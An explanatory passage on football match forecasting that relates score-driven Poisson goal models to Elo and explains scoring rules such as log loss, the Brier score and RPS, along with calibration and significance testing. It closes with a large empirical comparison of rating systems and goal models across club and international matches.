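Score-driven models track changes in team strength with less computation. "Score" here is the statistical term for the gradient of the log-likelihood, not the result of the match. After each match, the model moves the two teams' strengths one step along this gradient.

For independent Poisson goals, the gradient is very simple. If Redhaven score x goals, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on μ₁ is

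x ln μ₁ − μ₁

Since ln μ₁ contains Redhaven's attack, the derivative with respect to that attack is x − μ₁, Redhaven's actual goals minus its expected goals. The derivative with respect to Eastmere's defence is μ₁ − x. Eastmere's goals change Eastmere's attack and Redhaven's defence in the same way.

The table shows the changes to Redhaven's strengths after three different wins over Eastmere, with an illustrative step size of 0.03.

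| Result | Change in attack | Change in defence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | −0.018 | +0.033 | +0.015 |
| 4–3 | +0.072 | −0.057 | +0.015 |
| 3–1 | +0.042 | +0.003 | +0.045 |

A 1–0 win lowers the estimate of Redhaven's attack, because they scored less than expected, and raises the estimate of their defence. A 4–3 win raises the attack estimate and lowers the defence estimate. Elo would treat both wins alike.

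In the bivariate Poisson version, the gradient also subtracts the goals that the model attributes to the shared count, so a 1–1 draw is slightly weaker evidence about either team's attack. Koopman and Lit add a pull towards each team's long-run level, which a forecaster can switch off. They use one step size for every club's attack and another for every club's defence. Such a model took them less than ten seconds to fit, compared with about an hour for the state-space version, and its forecasts were no worse in any of the six leagues they tested.

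Any quantity that a model doesn't update can still become inaccurate. Koopman and Lit's model keeps home advantage constant, and when Ridall and colleagues ran it on later Premier League seasons, it did particularly badly in 2020/21. They attribute this to the empty stadiums. Their own model could adjust because it lets home advantage change from match to match.

### Elo as the same kind of model

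The Poisson update has the same form as Elo's. Elo multiplies the difference between actual and expected score by K, and the goal model multiplies the difference between actual and expected goals by a step size. Holý and Černý show that both are cases of one general method. The designer chooses a probability distribution for the observed results that depends on the strengths, then moves the strengths along the gradient of the distribution's logarithm. A logistic distribution for wins and losses gives Elo.

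They also work out the intermediate case, where each team has a single rating and the update uses the goal difference. With a Skellam distribution for the goal difference, the rating changes in proportion to the actual difference minus the expected one. This explains the last column of the table above. The 1–0 and 4–3 wins both beat the expected margin of 0.5 by half a goal, so this rating would rise by the same amount after each.

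| What the system observes | Assumed distribution | What moves the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Actual minus expected score |
| Goal difference | Skellam, one rating per team | Actual minus expected goal difference |
| Each side's goals | Independent Poisson, attack and defence | Actual minus expected goals, for each side |

Elo and goal models can both update after every match, and both can be refitted to the whole record. They differ in how much of the result they use and in the distribution they assume for it.

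The choice of distribution affects whether a team can lose rating points after a win. A winner never loses points under Elo, but under the Skellam version, a team expected to win by two goals loses points after a 1–0 win. That is reasonable for forecasting, but players and supporters might find it hard to accept. Because Holý and Černý care more about fair ratings than accurate forecasts, they object to pulling strengths back towards a long-run level, which builds a team's past standing into its future ratings. A forecaster can instead check whether the pull improves the forecasts.

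Their Skellam example also needs adjusting for football. It gives two equal teams one expected goal each in every league, so their chance of a draw is always 30.9%. Adding a constant for the league's level of scoring fixes this without changing the form of the update.

### The costs of modelling goals

Two strengths per team are harder to estimate than one. At the Premier League averages above, a typical club scores about 52 goals in a season. If goals follow a Poisson distribution, the random error in that total is about √52, or 7 goals, which is 14%. An error of that size in Redhaven's attack, in either direction, would change their expected goals against Eastmere to about 1.4 or 1.8, and their chance of winning to 44% or 54%. Errors in the other three strengths add to the uncertainty in the forecast.

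But ratings have a similar problem. At K = 20, random error in the gap between two settled Elo ratings moves the expected score in an even match by about 8 percentage points.

Sequential updating keeps the number of constants small. Koopman and Lit's score-driven model has only six, including the home advantage and the covariance, regardless of the number of clubs. But each club also needs starting values for attack and defence. When they estimated these together with the constants, the forecasts got worse, so they reserved the first season of data for setting the starting values.

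Freak results are another problem, because the Poisson gradient has no upper limit, whereas an Elo rating can't move by more than K points after one match. When Newcastle won 8–0 at Sheffield United in September 2023, Ridall and colleagues' simpler model had given them about 1.5 expected goals. With a step size of 0.03, the extra 6.5 goals would raise Newcastle's expected goals in later matches by more than 20%. Adding a shared random factor, which allows for unusually open matches, reduces the surplus to about 5.6 goals with the fitted values, but the update is still very large for one match.

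Finally, the forecast depends on the assumed distribution even when the expected goals are right. All four rows below use 1.6 and 1.1 expected goals:

| Distribution | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 49.0% | 24.9% | 26.2% |
| Bivariate Poisson, covariance 0.1 | 48.8% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Dixon–Coles, ρ = −0.060 | 48.2% | 26.3% | 25.4% |
| Shared random factor, standard deviation 0.39 | 47.6% | 27.1% | 25.4% |

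The draw probability varies by about two percentage points and the home-win probability by less than one and a half. Luck in Redhaven's attack over a season could alone move the home-win probability by five points in either direction. A better estimate of the expected goals is therefore likely to improve forecasts of the result more than a better distribution around them would. The distribution matters more for estimating the probability of a particular score.

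## How are probability forecasts of matches scored and compared?

Nobody can observe the true probability of a match outcome, so researchers judge forecasts by the actual results. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number based on the result, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many matches. The choice of rule matters most when two forecasters are nearly equally good.

### Why the share of correct picks is a poor measure

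The simplest measure is how often the result that a forecaster rated most likely happened. Suppose Redhaven's true chances against Milbrook are 49% for a win, 26% for a draw and 25% for a defeat. One forecaster gives these probabilities, and another gives 90%, 6% and 4%. Both pick Redhaven, so both would be right 49% of the time, although the second is far too confident.

Counting picks also ignores draws almost completely. In Davidson's model with ν = 0.8, a draw is never the most likely result, so a forecaster could halve every draw probability without changing any picks.

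*Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* compares forecasts for 600 Champions League and Europa League matches. Always picking the most common past result was right 51.0% of the time, Elo was right 55.8%, and forecasts based on squad market values did best at 57.7%. A simple average of the Elo and market-value forecasts made five fewer correct picks than market values alone, but its probabilities scored better on log loss and RPS. The study reports the share of correct picks only as a descriptive measure.

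### Three scoring rules

Write p_H, p_D and p_A for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win. Let o_H, o_D and o_A be 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the other two. For one match,

log loss = −ln(probability given to the result that happened)

Brier score = (p_H − o_H)² + (p_D − o_D)² + (p_A − o_A)²

RPS = ½ × [(p_H − o_H)² + (p_H + p_D − o_H − o_D)²]

A lower score is better on all three measures. The ranked probability score (RPS) uses cumulative probabilities, first of a home win and then of a home win or a draw. The second is one minus the probability of an away win, so its squared error equals (p_A − o_A)². In football, RPS is therefore the Brier score without its draw term, divided by two.

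Suppose the home side wins, and two forecasters had both given it a 50% chance:

| Home / draw / away | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 0.693 | 0.42 | 0.130 |
| 50 / 10 / 40 | 0.693 | 0.42 | 0.205 |

Suppose two forecasts both give a home win 50%, but the first gives a draw 40% and an away win 10%, while the second reverses those two figures. If the home team wins, log loss is the same for both because it depends only on the probability given to the actual result, which makes it a local score. The Brier score uses all three probabilities, but it is also the same for both because it doesn't matter which wrong result got the 40%. The ranked probability score (RPS) is better for the first forecast because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is.

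### Why honesty is the best policy

A forecaster who believes in the probabilities p but announces q expects a log loss of

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sums run over the three results. The first term on the right is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the match is and doesn't depend on the announcement. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. To see this, note that ln x is at most x − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is zero. Honesty therefore gives the lowest expected log loss.

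For Redhaven's match the entropy is 1.046. The overconfident forecast of 90%, 6% and 4% adds a divergence of 0.54, for a total of 1.59, which is far worse than the 1.099 from giving each result a probability of one third. A small error, such as moving four percentage points from an away win to a home win, adds only 0.005, so nearly all of a good forecaster's log loss comes from the unpredictability of the match.

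The Brier score and RPS are proper scoring rules too, because the expected value of each is the sum of an unavoidable part and a squared error. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* argues that only proper rules evaluate probabilities consistently, even when nobody is trying to game them.

Log loss penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily than the Brier score does. In a contest with two outcomes, forecasting 1% when the true probability is 2% adds about 20 times as much to the expected log loss as forecasting 49% when it is 50%, whereas the Brier score penalises both errors equally. Log loss is infinite if a forecaster gives 0% to something that happens. A single 0.1% forecast that comes true adds 0.018 to the average log loss over a 380-match season. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, compares the infinite penalty to the ruin of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong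 outcome.

If a gambler bets to maximise long-run growth against a bookmaker with no profit margin, the average growth rate equals the bookmaker's log loss minus the gambler's. With a log loss 0.01 below the bookmaker's, the gambler's money would grow by about 1% per match.

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if only the winner gets a prize. MacKay won the first prediction tournament of York's mathematics department, in 2010. To protect a late lead, MacKay submitted probabilities that were more cautious than the calculated ones and almost exactly matched the bookmakers', which the runner-up had been submitting all along. A player in second place has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate probabilities in the hope of catching up. MacKay recommends collecting all the forecasts in advance, as was done in the competition that Penn and Donnelly won.

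### Should a score respect the order of the results?

In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton argued that a scoring rule should treat a draw as closer to a home win than an away win is. When the home side leads by one goal, the away side needs one goal to draw and two to win. They reasoned that, after a home win, a rule should therefore penalise probability given to an away win more than probability given to a draw. To test scoring rules, they devised five pairs of forecasts, each with a match result, and chose the pairs so that one forecast was, in their view, clearly better. No rule from nine earlier football studies gave the better forecast the better score in all five pairs, but the ranked probability score (RPS) did.

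In their most contentious pair, the forecasts for a home win, draw and away win were 57/33/10 and 60/20/20, and the home team won. They favoured 57/33/10, although it gave the home win less probability, because a gambler betting against an away win would have found it more useful. Lower scores are better, and 57/33/10 has a slightly lower RPS (0.097 against 0.100). But 60/20/20 has a lower log loss (0.511 against 0.562) and a lower Brier score (0.240 against 0.304).

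In *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019, published in a journal in 2021), Wheatcroft replied that a single result can't show which forecast was better, because that depends on the true probabilities. If the home side were certain to win, 60/20/20 would be the better forecast, yet 57/33/10 would get the better RPS every time because it gives a higher probability to a draw that could never happen. Moving three percentage points of the 57/33/10 forecast from the draw to the away win would reverse the RPS ranking. For the gambler, Wheatcroft suggests scoring the forecast of "no away win" separately.

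Wheatcroft then asked how many matches each rule needs to identify a perfect forecaster. The first experiment used Constantinou and Fenton's five pairs of forecasts. For each simulated match, one forecast in the pair was chosen at random as the true probabilities. The perfect forecaster gave that forecast and the rival gave the other. Log loss generally identified the perfect forecaster at least as often as the other rules, except in some very short runs of matches. RPS did notably badly on the pair 60/25/15 and 60/15/25.

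Both forecasts give the home side 60%, so a home win is no evidence for either. When the home side wins, log loss and the Brier score are equal for the two forecasters, but RPS gives 60/25/15 a better score, which only adds noise. By a normal approximation, log loss and the Brier score need about 105 matches to identify the perfect forecaster 95% of the time, and RPS needs about 170.

Wheatcroft's second experiment was more realistic. He converted the odds for 39,343 matches into probabilities and, for each simulated match, drew one set at random as the true probabilities. The perfect forecaster used this set, while its rival used a similar set from another match. When the two sets differed by an average of less than 0.01 or 0.025 per result, log loss identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then RPS. With limits of 0.05 and 0.1, log loss still tended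 to do significantly better than the Brier score and RPS, which performed about equally well.

This is good evidence that RPS wastes information, but the experiments were set up so that another rule was very unlikely to beat log loss. When one of two forecasters is exactly right, comparing their total log losses amounts to a likelihood-ratio test. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test is better at separating two fully specified hypotheses.

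Real forecasters are all imperfect, and then proper rules can disagree however many matches there are, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out. Wheatcroft leaves most of this problem to future work. Redhaven's match shows what is at stake. If the truth is 49/26/25, these forecasts raise the expected scores by the following amounts:

| Forecast | Error | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
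|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 / 26 / 21 | Redhaven too strong | +0.0051 | +0.0032 | +0.0016 |
| 47 / 30 / 23 | Draw 4 points too high | +0.0041 | +0.0024 | +0.0004 |
| 46 / 32 / 22 | Draw 6 points too high | +0.0089 | +0.0054 | +0.0009 |

Overstating the draw by six points is the worst of these errors under log loss and the Brier score, but under RPS it is less serious than misjudging Redhaven's strength by four. Rating systems and goal models calculate the draw probability in very different ways, so a comparison based on RPS alone could miss much of that difference.

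The dispute hasn't changed practice much. *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction* (2024), a review, leans towards log loss but says the value of respecting the order of the results is debated. Clegg, Song and Cartlidge (2026), in *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting*, report both scores because of Wheatcroft's argument. The UEFA study also reports both, but uses RPS as its main measure because it respects the order. Log loss seems the better main measure for forecasts of the result because it uses the evidence more efficiently and takes full account of draws, though RPS is worth reporting so that readers can compare studies.

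The dispute disappears in contests without draws. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (Guan and Tung, 2026), a study of a team video game, shows that RPS has only one term in such contests, (p − o)². The Brier score as defined above has two equal terms, so it is exactly twice as large and always ranks forecasts in the same order.

### The same forecast on different scales

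Researchers calculate scores with the same name in different ways. The table shows the score of a forecaster who gives each of the three results one third:

| Rule | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Usual definition | 1.099 |
| Log loss | Logarithm to base 2, as in Wheatcroft | 1.585 |
| Log loss | Average of three yes-or-no losses, as in Shelopugin and Sirotkin | 0.637 |
| Brier score | Sum over three results | 0.667 |
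| Brier score | Half the sum, as in MacKay | 0.333 |
| Brier score | One third of the sum, as in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* | 0.222 |
| RPS | Usual definition, after a win for either side | 0.278 |
| RPS | Usual definition, after a draw | 0.111 |

Some authors also leave out the ½ in RPS, multiply it by 100, or reverse the sign so that higher is better. Most of these versions differ only by a constant factor. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's log loss is a different measure, which averages the log losses for three separate questions: "home win or not", "draw or not" and "away win or not". This score is still proper but no longer local. If the home side wins, a forecast of 50/25/25 scores 0.423 and one of 50/40/10 scores 0.436, whereas the usual log loss is 0.693 for both.

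No exact conversion exists between the two, but differences between forecasters are roughly half as large on the averaged scale. For the first two errors in Redhaven's match, the increases would be 0.0026 and 0.0019 instead of 0.0051 and 0.0041.

### A fair comparison

Scores are comparable only if the forecasters predicted the same matches. A perfect forecaster would average a log loss of 1.05 on matches like Redhaven's, but only 0.63 on matches where the true probabilities are 80%, 13% and 7%. A model can therefore score better in one league than in another simply because the first has more one-sided matches.

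To be comparable, forecasts must also be made at the same point before or during a match. Clegg and colleagues averaged the RPS of prices on the Betfair betting exchange over every minute of play, including the last ones, when most results are nearly settled. Their figure of 0.128 is therefore not comparable with the 0.20 or so that is normal for forecasts made before a football match.

It can be hard to compare models on the same matches even within one study, because some models can't forecast for newcomers. Guan and Tung dropped 115 of their 1,027 test games because a team had no earlier game on the side of the map it was playing. This keeps the comparison fair to both models, but it removes games in which handling uncertainty well might have helped most.

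Each forecast should use only earlier results, and every model should be tuned with equal care. If a newly tuned goal model is compared with Elo using K = 20 and a home bonus copied from a website, the result will mostly reflect the difference in tuning. Shelopugin and Sirotkin avoided this by tuning Elo on the training seasons, trying K from 10 to 50, home bonuses from 40 to 160 points and a range of draw parameters. The best K was 35 and the best home bonus was 100 points. Neither was at the edge of its range, which would have suggested that a better value might lie outside it.

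In their main test, Guan and Tung refit their models before every game, but they chose the tuning constants of their preferred model from the first 500 games and then kept them fixed. Choosing the constants by their score on the test matches would have given that model the benefit of hindsight, even if each forecast used only earlier results.

### Paired differences

Almost every forecaster scores badly when an outsider wins. Treating the uncertainties in two forecasters' average scores as separate ignores this shared luck. A paired comparison cancels most of it by subtracting one forecaster's score from the other's in each match.

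Let d be the difference between the two models' scores in one match. The standard error of the average difference over n matches is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. In its simplest form, the Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference by this standard error, and a result beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A bootstrap instead draws n matches at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average difference. It does this a thousand times or more, and the middle 95% of these averages form a confidence interval.

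Pairing can greatly reduce the standard error of the difference between two models' average scores. In one of Guan and Tung's tests, the scores of their two main models had a correlation of 0.969, so the standard error of the difference was about a quarter of the standard error of either model's own average. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would have made the standard error of the difference nearly six times as large.

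These methods assume that the differences are independent between matches. Clegg and colleagues made a forecast at every minute of 280 matches, but all the forecasts within a match share one final result, so their bootstrap draws whole matches. The UEFA study treats matches between the same two clubs in the same season and competition as one group.

Testing many subsets creates another risk, since one may look significant by luck. Guan and Tung compared their models within six regional leagues and lowered the 5% threshold to 0.83% to allow for this. In the Asia-Pacific league, one model led by 0.046 over 86 games, with a p-value below 0.0001, but that is not enough to settle which model is better. The other model had led in an earlier version of the analysis, which was done before a change to the first model and without eleven of the league's games. Both models also scored worse in this league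 than a constant forecast of 50%.

### How many matches does it take?

In one of Shelopugin and Sirotkin's comparisons between a rating system and a goal model, the 95% interval for the difference in log loss was about ±0.00045. It took 311,152 club matches to make it that narrow. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so the same comparison on fewer matches would give roughly these intervals:

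| Matches | 95% interval, averaged log loss |
|---|---|
| 380 (one Premier League season) | ±0.013 |
| 1,140 (three seasons) | ±0.007 |
| 10,000 | ±0.0025 |
| 100,000 | ±0.0008 |
| 311,152 | ±0.00045 |

These figures use the averaged log loss, so the interval for one season would be about ±0.025 on the usual scale. That is as large as the effect of misjudging Redhaven's chances by nearly nine percentage points in every match. Detecting a difference of 0.001 on the averaged scale would take about 63,000 matches, or 166 Premier League seasons.

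The width also depends on how similar the forecasts are. Two versions of the same rating system usually agree more closely than a rating and a goal model do, so a few seasons may be enough to show which version is better. One season can't reliably rank two good models from different families, and finding no significant difference after 380 matches is very weak evidence that they are equally good.

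The UEFA study's moderate sample of 600 matches leaves little doubt that Elo is useful, but it can't show whether Elo or squad values forecast better. Elo's RPS was 0.033 lower than that of a forecaster who always gave the past frequencies of each result. The difference between Elo and squad values was only 0.002, with an interval from 0.004 in favour of Elo to 0.008 in favour of squad values.

### Calibration

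A calibration check compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies, which can reveal some faults in a forecast that an average score doesn't. The usual method is to sort forecasts into probability bands and check, for example, whether home sides given about a 30% chance of winning won about 30% of the time.

MacKay gives a standard formula that connects calibration with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, with only one squared term per match,

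Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + reliability

Here f is the overall frequency of the event. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequencies in the different bands and f, and reliability is the average squared distance between the forecasts and the frequencies in their own bands. A large reliability term means poor calibration, despite its name.

Suppose home sides win 45% of matches. A forecaster who says 45% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.2475. A second forecaster splits the matches into two equal groups, in which home sides win 60% and 30% of the time. Forecasting those percentages lowers the score by 0.0225, to 0.225. A third forecaster finds the same groups but overconfidently says 70% and 20%, which scores 0.235 and loses almost half of the improvement. Forecasts taken directly from noisy Elo ratings are overconfident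 in the same way. Refitting the scale corrects this without changing which matches the forecaster considers one-sided.

The calibration slope can summarise this kind of error in a single number. It is the factor by which to multiply the forecasts' log-odds so that they best fit the results, so a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. Guan and Tung's preferred model had a slope of 0.98 when they refitted it before each game, but 0.81 when they fitted it once on the oldest 80% of games and tested it on the rest.

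Forecasts can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for particular groups of matches. Shelopugin and Sirotkin compared actual scores with their model's expected scores for clubs that had just changed division. The two matched exactly for promoted clubs, but relegated clubs scored 0.021 less per match than expected, about ten times the noise for a group of 59,648 matches. An error of that size raises the usual log loss by only about 0.001 in those matches, so it would barely change the average over all matches.

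Across 142 leagues in international club matches, the average absolute error was 0.042 per match, when luck alone would have produced about 0.040. Japanese clubs were an exception, scoring 0.111 more per match than expected over 181 matches, about three times the noise.

Expected scores can't reveal errors in the draw probability. Win/draw/loss forecasts of 49/26/25 and 47/30/23 percent both give an expected score of 0.62, so a thorough check includes testing the draw probabilities separately.

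### Base rates and betting odds

A log loss of 0.98 means little without a baseline. Giving each result a probability of one third is a very weak baseline, because anybody who follows football knows that home sides win more often than visitors. Base rates, the frequencies of home wins, draws and away wins in earlier matches, are better. In the UEFA study they had a log loss of 1.029, compared with 1.099 for equal probabilities and 0.932 for Elo. The frequencies have to come from earlier matches because no forecaster could have known those of the test season.

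Some authors report a skill score, the percentage by which a forecaster improves on the base rates. In the UEFA study, Elo improved on them by 9% under log loss and 14% under RPS. The percentages depend on the scoring rule and on how predictable the matches are, and MacKay warns that rescaling scores this way doesn't make different tournaments comparable.

Betting odds are a much harder benchmark to beat. Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.95 on Redhaven, 3.60 on the draw and 3.80 on Milbrook, so that a winning £1 bet on Redhaven returns £1.95. The inverses of the odds are 0.513, 0.278 and 0.263, which add up to 1.054 rather than 1 because the odds include the bookmaker's profit margin. Dividing each inverse by the total gives probabilities of 49%, 26% and 25%. Wheatcroft uses this method, which assumes that the margin is proportionally the same on each result.

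According to Clegg and colleagues, betting markets have consistently made better pre-match forecasts than models, including in a 2010 test of Elo ratings. The gap partly reflects team news that past results don't contain, so a model that trails the odds isn't necessarily a failure.

When the odds were taken also matters, because odds taken after a game has ended already reflect the winner. Guan and Tung timed each game from the first frame of its recorded play because the start times in their data were sometimes wrong by several hours.

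### Scoring the scoreline

Goal models also predict the exact score, and log loss scores those forecasts in the same way. For Redhaven against Eastmere, with 1.6 and 1.1 expected goals, the independent Poisson model gives 2–1 a probability of 9.5%. If the match ends 2–1, the log loss is 2.358, the sum of 0.714 for the home win and 1.644 for the score being 2–1 given that Redhaven won. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities for this match would average about 2.94 for the score, compared with a little over 1 for the result, because there are many more possible scores than results.

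Scorelines test the assumed distribution of goals more sharply than results do. If the Dixon–Coles correction described Redhaven's match exactly, leaving it out would raise the expected log loss by about 0.0012 for the score but only about 0.0005 for the result.

Many published predictions give a single scoreline and no probabilities, so these rules cannot evaluate them properly. *Evaluating strange forecasts* (2021) recommends encompassing regressions, which include two forecasts in one model and test whether each adds information to the other. It found that scoreline and probability forecasts generally each added information to the other.

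A rating system that produces only win, draw and loss probabilities can't enter these tests unless somebody adds a model of goals.

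## Which is more accurate on the same football matches?

Shelopugin and Sirotkin tested rating systems and goal models on the same 311,152 club matches and 3,637 matches between national teams. In domestic football, their modified Glicko system and their goal models were equally accurate, and Elo was clearly worse. When clubs from different countries met, the modified Glicko was the most accurate. Most of its advantage over Elo in those matches comes from the starting rating it gives each club.

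### The matches and the forecasters

The club results come from the website Flashscore and run from January 2000 to September 2026. They cover 8,402 clubs from 252 leagues in 166 countries and include first and second divisions, domestic cups and continental competitions. Third divisions are missing, so a club that drops out of the second division disappears from the data until it returns. The 12,618 national-team matches begin in 1998. Nearly three-quarters of them are qualifiers, and none are friendlies. Every forecast is for the result after 90 minutes, even if the match went to extra time.

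Elo is the simplest of the forecasters. It uses Davidson's draw formula, with the same K-factor, home bonus and draw parameter for all leagues, and every club starts at the same rating.

The goal models all use the same expected goals, from the gradient-boosting program LightGBM. Its inputs are mostly the goals that the two sides scored and conceded in their last 5, 10, 20 and 30 matches, along with the venue, days of rest, the tournament and the two clubs' leagues. Shelopugin and Sirotkin turned the expected goals into result probabilities in three ways: with independent Poisson distributions, with the Dixon–Coles correction, and with scoring rates that depend on the current score. They fitted the constants for the last two on 90,979 matches kept out of LightGBM's training data, because its forecasts for matches it had trained on would have been unrealistically good.

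The modified Glicko is much more closely adapted to football than Glickman's original. Each league has its own starting rating, home advantage and draw parameters. Ratings become less certain between seasons, and clubs gain or lose rating points when they change division. The system also takes one input from the goal model, the expected total number of goals in the match.

### Results for clubs

The table gives log losses for the test seasons, which began in 2021 or later.

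| Forecaster | All club matches (311,152) | Domestic (301,671) | International (9,481) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.5911 | 0.5909 | 0.5980 |
| Independent Poisson | 0.5839 | 0.5845 | 0.5635 |
| Dixon–Coles | 0.5836 | 0.5843 | 0.5639 |
| Score-dependent rates | 0.5836 | 0.5842 | 0.5633 |
| Modified Glicko | 0.5836 | 0.5845 | 0.5550 |

This is the averaged log loss, on which most differences are about half their usual size. The study didn't test a forecaster that uses only base rates. But home sides took roughly 0.4 points more per match than visitors in these seasons, and 26% of matches were draws, so always forecasting a 44% chance of a home win, 26% of a draw and 30% of an away win would score about 0.62. Elo therefore improves on base rates by about four-fifths as much as the best single models do.

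Over all club matches, Elo's log loss was 0.0075 higher than the modified Glicko's, with a 95% interval from 0.0070 to 0.0079, so the gap is still too large to be luck. Moving nearly seven percentage points from an away win to a home win in a perfect forecast for Redhaven against Milbrook would raise log loss by about the same amount.

The modified Glicko and the goal models were almost level. The modified Glicko differed from the model with score-dependent rates by 0.0001, with an interval from 0.0004 in the rating system's favour to 0.0005 in the goal model's. The modified Glicko had the best Brier score and RPS of any single model over all matches, but by margins just as small. Averaging the two forecasts gave a log loss of 0.5803, better than either alone, so their errors can't all have been the same.

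In international matches, the modified Glicko led the same goal model by 0.0083 (interval 0.0054 to 0.0113) and Elo by 0.0430 (interval 0.0392 to 0.0469). The intervals come from resampling individual matches with the fitted parameters held fixed. They may be somewhat too narrow, because an error in one league's level affects every match its clubs play abroad, but the lead over Elo is far too large for this to matter.

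Refining the distribution of scores made very little difference. Compared with independent Poisson goals, the Dixon–Coles correction lowered the log loss over all club matches by 0.00026, and score-dependent rates lowered it by 0.00033. The Dixon–Coles reduction is about what we should expect if the correction is right, since leaving it out of Redhaven's match against Eastmere raised the log loss by roughly 0.00025.

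In international matches, the Dixon–Coles correction made the forecasts slightly worse. This may be noise, or it may be because the correction, with the fitted constant, makes draws more likely, while recent Champions League seasons have had unusually few. Winkelmann, Michels and Deutscher (2025), in *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League*, report that 12.5% of league-phase matches in the 2024/25 Champions League were draws, compared with 26.4% in four leading domestic leagues the season before. They suggest that the new format, with all 36 clubs in one table, gives teams less reason to settle for a draw. Their own Dixon–Coles model for the two competitions was only slightly better than independent Poisson, with an average loss of 0.9412 against 0.9415.

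### Why starting ratings matter

Under Elo, a league match moves points from one club to another, so the league's average rating stays the same. That average can change only when its clubs play clubs from outside the league, or when clubs join or leave it. Continental and intercontinental competitions make up just 2.8% of the club matches in the data.

Suppose Redhaven's league is really 400 points stronger than a league abroad, but every club in both started at 1500. A typical club from each league meets the other on neutral ground. Elo gives each an expected score of 0.5, although the stronger club's should be about 0.83. With K = 35, about 12 points pass to the stronger league on average. If both leagues have 20 clubs, this corrects the difference between their averages by only 1.2 points out of 400. At first, only the club that played the match has the extra points, and they spread to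 its domestic rivals through league matches.

An error of 400 points is realistic. Shelopugin and Sirotkin's estimated starting ratings have a standard deviation of 253 points across leagues, so the difference between two randomly chosen leagues has a standard deviation of about 360 points.

American college sport has a milder form of the problem. According to *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings* (2026), each of the 136 teams in the top division of college football plays only 12 or 13 games. About 40% of the games are between teams from different conferences, the groups in which teams play most of their schedule, compared with 2.8% in club football. The paper still rates the direct connections between teams as low.

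Shelopugin and Sirotkin removed one part of their system at a time to test what each contributes. The table shows how much each removal raised the log loss after they re-estimated the settings that all leagues share.

| Part removed | All club matches | Domestic | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home advantage | 0.0096 | 0.0094 | 0.0181 |
| Starting ratings by league | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | 0.0433 |
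| Expected total goals | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 0.0018 |
| Extra uncertainty between seasons | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | −0.0010 |
| Starting bonus for newcomers | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Adjustment at promotion and relegation | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |

Without starting ratings by league, the modified Glicko's log loss in international matches would be about 0.598, the same as Elo's, so its other refinements, such as rating deviations and league-by-league home advantage, would give it no visible advantage there. In domestic matches the starting ratings hardly matter, because opponents usually come from the same league and only the difference between their ratings counts.

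### Setting and keeping the level of a league

Domestic results give almost no information about how one country compares with another, so the countries' relative levels have to be estimated from a small number of international matches. Shelopugin and Sirotkin gave each continental club match four times the weight of a domestic one, and each Club World Cup match ten times. If a country had fewer than 30 international matches, they capped its leagues' starting ratings at 1400, below the average of 1500, reasoning that such leagues are usually weak.

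Levels can also drift. An earlier version of the system had separate settings for promotion and relegation in every league. In some leagues, promoted clubs ended up gaining more points each summer than relegated clubs lost. The surplus built up over 25 seasons, and clubs from those leagues were overrated when they played abroad. The current version uses one amount per country, 38 points on average, which promoted clubs gain and relegated clubs lose.

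A club that arrives from outside the data starts 90 points above the average rating of the clubs that have just left. This still adds a few points to the league each year. Shelopugin and Sirotkin tried subtracting these points from the other clubs, but the forecasts got worse for newcomers, relegated clubs and international matches. Leagues with regular international fixtures apparently don't need the points added and removed to balance exactly, because those fixtures already correct their ratings.

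*Relegation, promotion and the components of scoring in water polo* (2026) describes a model by Ridall and Titman that starts all promoted English clubs at the same strength. They found a club's form in the lower division barely informative, which they attributed to clubs rebuilding their squads after promotion. The modified Glicko instead keeps each club's own rating when it is promoted. Promoted clubs scored exactly as expected on average, but that doesn't settle which approach is better, because the average could be the same if the system overrated second-division champions and underrated the other promoted clubs.

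The league levels matched results fairly well in the test seasons. Among leagues with at least 20 international matches, 4.2% had results more than two standard errors away from the forecasts, about as many as chance would produce. Ukrainian clubs were among the exceptions and scored 0.082 less per match than expected. Many players had left the country after 2022, and the clubs were playing their home matches abroad. Saudi clubs scored 0.051 more than expected, which fits the arrival of star players from 2023, although an error of that size over 196 matches could also be luck. A rating system can detect such changes only from international matches, which are few. Russian clubs have played almost none since 2022, so Shelopugin and Sirotkin leave the Russian leagues out of their published table.

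### What the goal model could learn about leagues

Shelopugin and Sirotkin say the goal models' forecasts are weaker in international matches because recent goals carry no information about the strength of a league. This is true of the goals themselves, since an average of two a match looks the same in Malta as in Spain. But LightGBM's inputs also include both clubs' leagues and the tournament, so it could learn that Spanish clubs tend to do better against foreign opponents than Maltese clubs with the same scoring record. It probably did learn some of this, since its forecasts beat Elo's by about 0.034 in international matches.

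It had little data to learn from, though, because only 24,222 of the roughly 912,000 training matches were international club matches, and these were spread over leagues worldwide. Giving each league its own starting rating uses these matches more efficiently, because it requires only one number per league, and a result against any foreign club helps to estimate that number.

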